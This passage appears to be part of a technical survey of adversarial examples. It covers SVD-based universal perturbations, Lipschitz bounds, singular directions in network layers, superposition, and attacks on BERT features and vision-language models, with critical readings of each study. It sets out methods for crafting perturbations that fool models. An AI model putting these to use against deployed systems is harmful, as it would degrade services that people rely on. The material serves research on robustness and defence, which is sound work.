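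Attacks in a small subspace can also succeed without shared directions. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an ImageNet attack that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen input values out of about 150,000 and succeeds over 98.6% of the time. A unit vector's projection onto a random subspace of that size typically has length 0.105, so restricting an attack on a linear network to that subspace makes the necessary perturbation only about ten times longer.

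*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) gives a general rule for attacks restricted to a subspace V of the input space X. Under an Lp budget, their success depends on

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

An attacker who keeps only a tenth of the dimensions can compensate by multiplying an L2 budget by √10 ≈ 3.2, or an L-infinity budget by 10. The success of a low-dimensional attack is evidence of shared directions only if the attack needs a smaller increase than this.

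### One direction from 64 images

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, turned the decomposition into a simple attack:

1. Run an ordinary attack on each of a few images.
2. Scale the resulting perturbations to length one and stack them.
3. Use the top right singular vector, scaled to the chosen length, as a universal perturbation.

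On CIFAR-10, the singular values of the attack directions dropped in a similar way for plain gradients, FGSM and DeepFool, so the concentration in a few directions is not peculiar to one algorithm. However, all three attacks follow the network's gradients, and the result does not cover patches or spatial deformations.

The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet for perturbations computed from the same 64 images. The percentages at the top are perturbation lengths relative to a typical image.

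| Network | Method | 4% | 7% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | SVD of gradients | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| | SVD of FGSM perturbations | 10% | 17% | 31% |
| | SVD of DeepFool perturbations | 12% | 20% | 37% |
| | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| ResNet50 | SVD of gradients | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| | SVD of FGSM perturbations | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| | SVD of DeepFool perturbations | 10% | 17% | 29% |
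| | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm | 9% | 16% | 28% |

The singular vector does as well as the more complicated algorithm when both use only 64 images. But the comparison doesn't include a random vector, and at a relative length of 4%, the rates are about the same as the 10% that random vectors of the same relative length achieved on CaffeNet. The networks differ, so this is only a rough check, but the results for small perturbations are weak evidence of a shared direction.

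More images would not have helped SVD much, since Kamath and colleagues found about the same fooling rates with 1,024 images as with 64. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues improves greatly with more data, and with 10,000 images it fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of new images at a perturbation size of 4%. SVD maximises the average squared alignment with the perturbations. It ignores their signs and the distance to each boundary, which both matter to a universal perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, reached a fooling rate of over 40% from 64 images by using singular vectors of Jacobians inside the network.

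Kamath and colleagues also proved a one-dimensional counterpart of the viability theorem. Let λ be the top eigenvalue's share of the total, and let δ be any number below √λ. If each image is moved along the top direction by 1/δ times the length of the longest original perturbation, the fooling rate is at most (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²) lower than under the original attack. With λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 27 percentage points, but each perturbation is twice as long as the longest original one. With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the bound is 88 points, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless the top eigenvalue makes up a large share of the total.

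The proof also shows only that most images' perturbations have a large enough component along the singular vector, and the sign of that component may differ between images. For a perturbation with one fixed sign, it guarantees only half the stated rate. The proof also assumes that any step that goes far enough along an image's own perturbation will fool the network, which holds if the boundary curves towards the image.

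### The gap between singular values, again

The Davis–Kahan theorem, on which the image-SVD theory depends, also applies to the stack. Here the gap between singular values determines how many images an attacker needs to estimate the leading direction. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, give an explicit bound. If no gradient is longer than L and the two largest eigenvalues differ by Δ, then with probability at least 1 − η, the direction estimated from N samples is off by an angle θ with

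sin θ ≤ (4√2 L²/Δ) · √(log(4n/η)/N).

For n = 64 inputs, Δ equal to half of L², and η = 0.05, the bound limits the angle to at most about 19° with 10,000 samples but gives no guarantee with 1,000. Kamath and colleagues' results with 64 images suggest that the bound is loose.

In the image-SVD theory, a small gap is supposed to make an image vulnerable, but in the stack it only makes one direction hard to distinguish from the next. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors has the same average squared alignment with the gradients, so by that measure they are all equally useful to an attacker.

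Lei and colleagues used the top eigenvector to attack decoders, which correct the errors that noise causes in transmitted messages. One neural decoder, ECCT, failed on about one message in 2,200 without an attack and one in 1,700 with random noise added. It failed on one in 360 under the standard universal attack, and on one in 150 under the top eigenvector at the same length. The eigenvector did more harm than the standard attack in all 16 comparisons at the two higher noise levels. Perturbations transferred well between neural decoders but poorly to conventional ones. The messages and the code were the same for both kinds, so the shared directions seem to come largely from what the neural decoders learned.

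### Counting directions at a single image

Tramèr and colleagues counted 44 perpendicular attack directions for one MNIST network, 25 of which also fooled a second network. These counts describe one image at a time, so they don't give the dimension of a subspace shared by many images.

The method starts from the gradient at the image and builds as many mutually perpendicular directions as possible that all point partly along it. If each must have at least a fraction α of its length along the gradient, the largest possible number is 1/α², rounded down. On a linear network, a perturbation of length ε in any of these directions reaches a boundary at distance r along the gradient if α is at least r/ε, so the number of directions is about (ε/r)². In this experiment, ε was about three times the average distance, which gives nine directions. Doubling ε would give 36. The measured average was higher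 than nine, partly because some images are much easier to attack than others. The most vulnerable had over 200 directions.

A linear classifier has only one sensitive direction, and it would produce the same kind of count. All the perpendicular directions succeed because each contains a little of that one. The number measures how generous the budget is relative to the distance to the boundary, so it can't tell us how many independent weaknesses the network has. It also depends heavily on the method:

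| Method, on fully connected MNIST networks | Directions found | Also fool the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation of the loss | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Search within the region where the network is exactly linear | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Directions aligned with the gradient | 44.28 | 24.87 |

The team also attacked an Android malware detector that uses 1,000 yes-or-no features. They looked for separate groups of at most ten features where changing any one group would fool the detector. On average, they found 42 such groups, 22 of which also fooled a second detector.

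### Why models share directions

Tramèr and colleagues explained the overlap between models by measuring how far apart their boundaries are. For a pair of MNIST networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was within 0.32 of the first. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was still only 0.63. A perturbation that goes a little past the first boundary therefore usually crosses both.

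Some of the shared directions may come from the data. The team shifted MNIST 3s and 7s towards the other class by an L2 distance of 4, parallel to the line between the average 3 and the average 7. This perturbation uses no information about any classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
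| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four classifiers became less accurate, although the shift affected the convolutional network much less. The perturbation was visible in some of the shifted digits as a faint trace of the other digit.

Two vulnerable models for the same task need not share adversarial directions if they use different features. Tramèr and colleagues added an artificial clue to images of 3s and 7s by altering two central pixels so that they had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear classifier can't use this clue, but a quadratic one can multiply the two values and classify every digit correctly. The linear classifier failed on ordinary FGSM perturbations and the quadratic one failed when the signs of the two pixels changed, but neither perturbation transferred to the other model. Without the clue, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred.

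### The same directions do the classifying

One defence is to remove the shared directions from every image before the network receives it. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr found that this also removes what the network uses to recognise the image.

They stacked DeepFool perturbations into a matrix, computed its singular vectors, and kept only the part of each image within the span of some of those vectors. A relatively small number of leading vectors was often enough for the network to correctly classify most of the images it normally gets right. The trailing vectors were much less useful. They then restricted DeepFool to the same subspaces. On MNIST and CIFAR, it needed only small perturbations in subspaces that contained much of the image, but large ones in the others.

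Some directions correspond to a particular class. One direction for a CIFAR-10 network looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, and adding or subtracting enough of it made the network classify almost any image as a frog. SVD does not determine a direction's sign, but the sign doesn't matter for a direction like this, because the boundary curves towards the image on both sides. Class-specific directions would also explain why the universal perturbations found by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues caused most images to be classified under a few dominant labels.

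Jetley and colleagues measured how much discarding directions hurts performance by shrinking ImageNet images and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet. This removes fine detail, including much of a DeepFool perturbation. They also tested the same perturbations scaled to several times their original length.

| Images reduced to | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original length | Three times | Ten times |
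|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels across (no reduction) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

Reducing the images to 100 pixels lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points. The fooling rate fell to 41.65%, but enlarging the perturbations tenfold brought it back up to 88.30%. Even then, the perturbations were only about 2.4% as long as the images. At the original length, the fooling rate was higher for the smaller sizes, perhaps because the blurring changed some of the network's answers. An attack designed for the network and the resizing step together worked as well as it had on the original network.

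Jetley and colleagues concluded that any robustness gained by suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy. Their evidence supports this for networks that have already had ordinary training. But resizing is an indirect test because it removes all kinds of detail, not just the leading singular vectors. A network can also learn to rely on other directions if its training changes. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, but the loss can be modest on CIFAR-10.

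### Low-rank perturbations

The rank of a single perturbation, viewed as an image matrix, does not determine whether different images share vulnerable directions. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32, or 1,024, pixels. If an attack on 1,024 images changes a different single pixel in each by the same amount, every perturbation has rank one as a 32 × 32 matrix. But the perturbations share no direction, so a matrix with the flattened perturbations as its rows has 1,024 equal singular values. If the attack instead adds the same noise pattern to every image, each perturbation can have the full rank of 32, but the stacked matrix has rank one.

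Perturbations of rank three or less do not form a subspace, because the sum of two of them can have rank six. The best such attacks on two images may therefore use completely different patterns.

Liu and colleagues claimed in April 2026 that single perturbations are nearly low-rank. To support this, they rebuilt CW perturbations for 1,000 images from only the top 20% of their singular values. The rebuilt perturbations had a median L2 length of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. Discarding singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so the team must also have rescaled or adjusted the rebuilt ones. If 2.44 is the length at which these still succeed, an attacker who discards four-fifths of the singular values needs perturbations only about 7% longer.

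Keeping a fifth of the singular values is not a severe restriction, however. As a rough estimate from random-matrix theory, the top 20% hold about 54% of the squared length even in a large square matrix of pure noise. *SRAP* gives a more detailed breakdown for PGD perturbations of ten face images, each 512 × 512 pixels:

| Singular values kept, out of 512 | Share of squared length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.90% |
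| 20 | 58.49% |
| 50 | 83.17% |
| 100 | 94.15% |

For noise of the same size, the top 50 would hold about 31%. The perturbations are therefore much more concentrated than noise, but no single component dominates. Typically, between 23 and 31 singular values exceeded the levels expected from noise, depending on the threshold. These perturbations targeted face-recognition networks, so the figures may differ for ordinary classifiers.

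Liu and colleagues' own attack relies on patterns shared between images and doesn't restrict the matrix rank of each perturbation. They computed gradients for a separate set of images on a different network, then trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct those gradients. The attacker searches only the patterns the autoencoder can produce. With this restriction, HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's answers, fooled a vision transformer on ImageNet with a median L2 perturbation length of about 1.1, compared with 1.63 without it. The transfer from one network to another suggests that they share vulnerable patterns. But the autoencoder may also favour smooth patterns, which could make the search easier even if the networks shared no particular weakness. Comparing this attack with one restricted to random smooth patterns would help separate the two explanations.

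## Sensitive directions inside the network

A stack of gradients shows which directions many images share, but not how the network turns a small step along them into a wrong answer. Researchers investigate this by taking the singular value decomposition of a matrix from the network, such as the weights of one layer or the Jacobian of all the layers up to some point. The singular values measure how much that part of the network amplifies a small change, and the right singular vectors are the directions of change that it amplifies most or least.

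### A limit on how far a perturbation can grow

Szegedy and colleagues used the singular values of each layer's weights to limit this amplification. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds constants and applies ReLU. The multiplication makes a perturbation at most σ times as long, where σ is the largest singular value of W. The constants cancel when we subtract the clean output from the perturbed one, and neither ReLU nor maximum pooling can lengthen a difference. A network f with K such layers therefore satisfies

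‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ σ₁σ₂…σ_K ‖δ‖.

The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which the output never changes by more than L‖δ‖, so the product of the singular values is an upper limit on L. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still gives the bound in this form. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks because it is easy to compute.

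A small bound can prove that a network is robust. If the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least m, no perturbation of L2 length below m/(√2 L) can change the predicted class. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) uses the product to train networks with certified robustness, but finds the equivalent bound for L-infinity perturbations loose.

Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large upper bound on a network's sensitivity allows for adversarial examples but doesn't show that any exist. They calculated bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can amplify a change in its input. These range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 793,000.

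### Why the bound is loose

The problem appears in a network with two inputs and three layers. Its weight matrices are diag(3, 1), diag(1, 3) and diag(3, 1), with ReLU after each of the first two layers.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the first input | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Change to the second input | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Product bound | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

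No perturbation can grow more than ninefold, because the middle layer is weak in the direction that the other two amplify. If the first input is negative, ReLU blocks small changes to it, which lowers the largest possible gain at that image to 3, a ninth of the bound of 27.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) calculates how much this misalignment can matter. The product is exact only if the strongest output direction of each layer becomes the strongest input direction of the next. The calculation assumes random directions in a high-dimensional space and layers whose largest singular value is far above the second. Under these assumptions, each ReLU layer makes the bound too high by a factor of about π, even with the most favourable pattern of active units. The bound is therefore about 10 times too high for a network with three linear layers and about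 3,000 times too high for one with eight.

The directions in trained networks are not random, and the singular values may be closer together. If a layer's two largest singular values are nearly equal, a perturbation that misses the strongest direction can still grow almost as much along the next one. Close singular values can therefore affect a network's sensitivity, but they are properties of its weights and so are the same for every image. Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so researchers estimate it.

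*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares three estimates for the five convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet.

| Method | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 2,510 |
| Largest singular value of the Jacobian at any of 500 images | 1.44 |
| Largest ratio of output distance to input distance, among a million random pairs of images | 0.0073 |

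The Jacobian accounts for misalignment and for the units that ReLU switches off at each image, and it gives an estimate about 1,700 times lower than the product. The gain between pairs of real images is about 200 times lower than the Jacobian estimate. This second gap shows that the network responds far more strongly to the worst small change than to the differences between photographs. The paper also infers from it that the most sensitive direction varies considerably from image to image, but a linear network, which has the same most sensitive direction everywhere, could produce the same gap if real images hardly differ along that direction.

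### Attacks and the strongest directions

Iterative attacks seem to find these directions. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that the attacks' perturbations align strongly with the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian.

The reason is that such attacks resemble the power method, a standard way to compute a leading singular vector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and then by the matrix's transpose. Each round multiplies the component along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the squares are 45 and 5. Starting from (1, 0), which has equal components along both singular vectors, the stronger component is 9 times the other after one round and 81 times after two. An iterative attack likewise runs the perturbed image forward through the network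 and a gradient back many times, while a single-step attack does this once. According to the paper, this is why training against single-step attacks, or penalising the gradient, protects poorly against iterative attacks.

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets used the same idea to make one perturbation for many images. They reasoned that a perturbation that greatly disturbs a hidden layer will probably change the final answer too. They looked for the (p,q)-singular vector of that layer's Jacobian J, the vector v that solves

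maximize ‖Jv‖_q, subject to ‖v‖_p = 1.

With p = q = 2, this is the ordinary leading singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose p = ∞ because universal perturbations are usually bounded in the L-infinity norm. They mostly used q = 10, which gives most weight to the outputs that change most. For one image and a single output, the solution is the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM.

To make the perturbation universal, they stacked the Jacobians for 64 images into one matrix. For an early layer of VGG-19, this matrix would have about 51 million rows and 150,528 columns and take up some 30 terabytes. They never stored it, because the power method needs only its products with vectors, which ordinary deep-learning software can compute.

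With pixel values changed by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, the best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. Sixteen images were enough to reach a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs roughly 3,000 images to reach 60%. However, it can go higher, while the singular vector's rate levelled off at about 63%.

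If amplification explained the success of these perturbations, we might expect layers with larger singular values to give higher fooling rates. They did not:

| Layer, from earlier to later | VGG-16 singular value | VGG-16 fooling rate | VGG-19 singular value | VGG-19 fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
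| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

Khrulkov and Oseledets found a rough correspondence between singular values and fooling rates across networks. ResNet50 had much smaller singular values than the VGG networks and was the hardest to fool. They also say VGG-19's singular values are generally larger than VGG-16's, which would fit VGG-19's higher fooling rate, but VGG-16's are larger at all four layers in the table. Three networks are also too few to establish a correlation.

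A layer's singular value is informative about vulnerability only when we compare it with what the later layers do. If we double the output of a ReLU layer and halve the next layer's weights, the network gives exactly the same answers, but the ReLU layer's singular value doubles.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than the perturbations made for those networks did. Many of the patterns looked like dense meshes of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that different networks all learn to detect edges and that false edges disrupt them all. Testing edge patterns made without any network would show how much of the effect depends on the singular vectors.

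Newer networks are less vulnerable to this attack. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, tried it on nine other models, using 256 images and the same budget. The fooling rate ranged from 13% for EfficientNetB3 to 50% for ResNet101, and was 26% for a vision transformer. Earlier layers were again the most useful. Small values of q worked better for most models, contrary to the 2017 results.

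### Internal representations and the weakest directions

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues (July 2026) studied the opposite end of the spectrum in three vision-language models (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5), which answer questions about images. They decomposed the weight matrices of individual layers and asked how much of a layer's input lies along the right singular vectors with the smallest singular values. Information along these directions hardly reaches the rest of the network.

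They first ran an existing attack on 100 images, using an objective that does not involve singular vectors. At two kinds of layer in the models' feed-forward blocks, the attack increased the share of the representation along the ten weakest directions, while the share along the ten strongest stayed the same or fell. The attention layers showed no such shift.

They then compared attacks that push representations towards one end of the spectrum. On Qwen2.5-VL, pushing towards the weakest directions changed the model's descriptions much more than pushing towards the strongest. On all three models, the attack that targets the weakest directions also did more damage than six existing attacks. Compared with the best existing attack, it reduced one measure of text similarity by a further 8% to 20% on Qwen2.5-VL, at most 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 0.8% on Gemma 3.

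The deliberate push is better evidence than the shift in the existing attack because it changes the supposed cause. But each setting used only 100 images, and the comparison between the two ends of the spectrum covers only one model. The measurements of how the shift develops during an attack come from two images on Gemma 3.

The shift could also be a side effect of the disturbance's size. Training fits a layer to the representations it normally receives, so clean representations may have unusually little of their length along the layer's weakest directions, and any large disturbance would then tend to increase that share. Random disturbances of the same size would show how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

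Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues explain the differences between the models by how many near-zero singular values they have. They counted the matrices outside the attention layers whose smallest singular value is below 0.001:

| Model | Matrices with a singular value below 0.001 | Matrices with a singular value above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.7% | 19.4% |
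| Gemma 3 | 12.2% | 11.3% |

Gemma 3 has the fewest matrices with a very small singular value and was the least affected, as the paper predicted. The paper says Qwen2.5-VL has the highest proportion of these matrices, but by its own count LLaVA-1.5 does. Ranking the models by large singular values gives the same order, so the counts can't establish whether the small or the large values matter. The counts also show only how many matrices have at least one very weak direction, not how many such directions there are.

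### Do "strongest" and "weakest" conflict?

The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different vectors and different matrices. Khrulkov and Oseledets studied the change to the image and decomposed the Jacobian of the network up to a chosen layer. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues studied the whole internal representation and decomposed the weights of the next layer. A small change to the image can grow through many layers and still leave the representation pointing in a direction that the next layer suppresses.

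Suppose a layer multiplies its input by diag(2, 0.01), and the clean representation is (3, 0), so the layer outputs (6, 0). If an attack rotates the representation to (0, 3), entirely along the weak direction, the output becomes (0, 0.03). The output changes by about 6, almost entirely because the representation lost its strong component, while the new weak component contributes only 0.03.

Adding a weak component without removing the strong one has little effect in this example. The representation (3, 3) has half its squared length along the weak direction, but its output is (6, 0.03). However, transformers usually rescale a representation to a standard length before passing it on. Rescaling (3, 3) to length 3 gives about (2.1, 2.1), and the output falls to about (4.2, 0.02). The weak component then reduces the output by taking up part of the fixed length. This could explain why pushing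 representations towards weak directions works, although the experiments do not isolate rescaling as the cause.

Researchers would have to measure both effects together in one network to check that they occur in the same attack. At each layer, they could compare how much of the change, and how much of the whole representation, lies along the strongest and weakest directions.

### Clean features and perturbations in a language model

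*Subspace Defense* decomposes representations instead of weights. The representations are the features that BERT, a language model, computes for sentences from film reviews and passes to a linear classifier, which decides whether each review is positive. The paper builds one matrix from the features of clean sentences, one from those of their adversarial versions, and one from the differences between the two. Attacks on text replace words or characters, so "perturbation" here means the resulting change in the features.

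The singular values of the clean features and of the perturbations fell faster than those of the adversarial features, which are the sum of the two. The paper concludes from this that clean features and perturbations occupy two low-dimensional subspaces with little overlap. If both lay in the same five-dimensional subspace, their sum would too, whereas the sum of features from two separate five-dimensional subspaces can spread over ten dimensions. This evidence is indirect because singular values contain no information about direction. The angles between the two subspaces would measure their overlap directly.

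Projecting adversarial features onto the leading directions of the clean features made the classifier more accurate under attack. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, so an attack must change that sum to change the answer. Since the projection corrected some answers, part of the damaging change must have been outside the clean subspace, and the classifier must have had weights there even though clean sentences hardly vary in those directions. Tanay and Griffin described the same structure for images, which they called boundary tilting. But the projection did not correct every answer, so some of the damaging change probably lies inside the clean subspace, which would limit how separate the clean and adversarial subspaces can be.

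The full defence learns a projection during training. It also uses adversarial training and a penalty that makes the retained features statistically independent of the discarded ones. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms.

| Training | IMDB reviews | AG News | SST-2 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
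| Adversarial, with projection | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Adversarial, with projection and independence penalty | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |

The paper attributes the improvement mainly to the projection. Yet adding only the projection to adversarial training helped slightly on two data sets and hurt on the third. Most of the gain appeared only when the independence penalty was added. If clean features and perturbations were already nearly separate, we would expect the projection to help more by itself.

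### Features that share dimensions

Singular vectors identify sensitive directions but don't explain why a trained network has them. One proposed reason is superposition. In this account, a network represents each feature of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap. Activating one feature then partly activates others, which researchers call interference. Interference causes little trouble on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

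For example, suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. Raising each of the 100 by only 0.05 raises the first by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, applied to features instead of pixels.

Superposition can also produce both strong and weak singular directions. Suppose a layer with two units stores three features along (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Activating them in the proportions 1 : 0.8 : 0.8 gives an activation 1.51 times as long as the vector of feature strengths, because the features reinforce one another. Activating them in the proportions −1.6 : 1 : 1 gives an activation of zero, because they cancel. If the layer had three units and stored the features along perpendicular directions of length 1, every combination would give an activation exactly as long as its vector of strengths.

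### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the account in small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each feature is rarer in the training data. The researchers trained 30 networks at different levels of feature rarity and attacked each with L2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Reconstruction errors under attack generally rose with the number of features per hidden unit. With an attack designed to distort one feature at a time, the correlation was about 0.99.

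Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making a network more robust changes its superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit, and in one comparison, average interference was twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one. But robustness did not depend only on the amount of superposition. Networks were less vulnerable when they stored features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

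Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition there. They used ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. As a stand-in for superposition, they measured how well a sparse autoencoder could rebuild each network's activations from a few directions at a time. More robust networks had smaller errors, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the activations of robust networks may simply vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild with or without superposition.

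In the last stage of ResNet18, the autoencoder used an average of 126 features for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD. This fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features. The average was only 128 under FGSM, although single-step attacks like it also fool many undefended networks. An attack therefore does not seem to have to activate many extra features at that stage to succeed.

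### Predicting attacks from interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial classification task. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network first compresses the input into m dimensions, using a matrix E, and then computes a score for each of k classes. If w_s and w_t are the vectors that give the scores of the original class and the wrong class, the best L2 perturbation is proportional to

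Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The more a third class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, the more the perturbation changes the evidence for that class. PGD perturbations matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. However, the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores, so we would expect a gradient attack on a linear network to follow it whether or not the features are in superposition.

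The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget. This result depends partly on how a successful attack is defined, because Stevinson and colleagues recomputed the correct class from the perturbed evidence. A network with enough dimensions can add up that evidence exactly, so perturbing it doesn't cause errors.

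The account also suggests that attacks transfer because the structure of the data can lead different networks to share weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied how the pieces of evidence occurred together. When the pieces of evidence were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred.

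For real images, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For every class other than the original and the target, they then measured how much an attack changed the class's score and how much the class's direction overlapped with the attack's direction. The table gives the correlation between the two for CIFAR-10.

| Dimensions for the ten classes | Accuracy on clean images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation |
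|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

A high correlation means that interference predicts an attack's side effects on other classes, but not that it makes the network easier to fool. In two dimensions, an attack has few ways to move towards one class and away from another, so strong side effects are almost unavoidable. With ten dimensions, the overlap between classes predicts little, yet ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have a robust accuracy of about zero. Their vulnerability must come mostly from something other than overlap between the class directions. It could still come from superposition in earlier layers, but testing this requires a reliable way to identify the features there.

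A network can also become crowded without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, the number of dimensions the representations effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation might therefore create vulnerability. In the linear and two-layer models discussed earlier, L2 regularisation instead made networks more robust. The two findings are compatible if regularisation shrinks the weights that respond to unused directions but also forces the remaining features closer together. The net effect on robustness could then differ between networks.

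Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on an MNIST classifier without hidden layers supports this caution. The classifier has far more inputs than classes, so its class directions don't have to overlap, yet FGSM fooled it on almost every digit.

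## What it means for an explanation to hold across attack types

Ong and colleagues claimed that only their theory generalises across attacks. An explanation can generalise in at least three ways:

- Shared trace: different attacks change some measurable property of the image in the same way.
- Shared directions: different attacks push images along the same few directions in input space.
- Shared law: one formula predicts how often attacks succeed under different norms and restrictions.

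Ong and colleagues measured spectral slopes that are evidence of a shared trace. Kamath and colleagues found similar singular values for gradients, FGSM and DeepFool, which is evidence of shared directions. Small examples show that neither result supports the other claim.

Two perturbations can have the same effect on an image's singular values but point in different directions. For example, brightening one pixel near the left edge of a plain grey image produces the mirror image of brightening the corresponding pixel on the right, so the two results have the same singular values. But the perturbations are perpendicular, and only the left one changes the output of a linear classifier whose only nonzero weight is on the left pixel.

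Conversely, two changes along the same direction can have opposite effects on the gap between a matrix's singular values. The matrix diag(2, 1) has singular values 2 and 1. Adding 0.5 to its lower right entry narrows the gap, giving 2 and 1.5, while subtracting 0.5 widens it, giving 2 and 0.5.

The same law can hold for different attacks even when their perturbations have no direction in common. For example, if two attackers control separate, randomly chosen tenths of the pixels, their perturbations are perpendicular, yet a formula based only on the number of pixels each controls predicts the same success rate for both.

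### Attacks have recognisable signatures

If all attacks left mainly the same trace, it should be hard to tell which attack produced a perturbation. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify the attack, using six classes: PGD, DeepFool, two versions of CW, a patch attack and clean images.

| What the network received | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
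|---|---|---|
| Attacked image only | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Attacked image and true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Attacked image and estimated perturbation | 94.2% | 85.5% |

*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports that a classifier can also recover the size of the budget from a perturbation. But some attacks resemble each other. In *PRAT* (2023), DeepFool, CW and a third gradient attack overlapped, while universal perturbations formed a clear, separate cluster.

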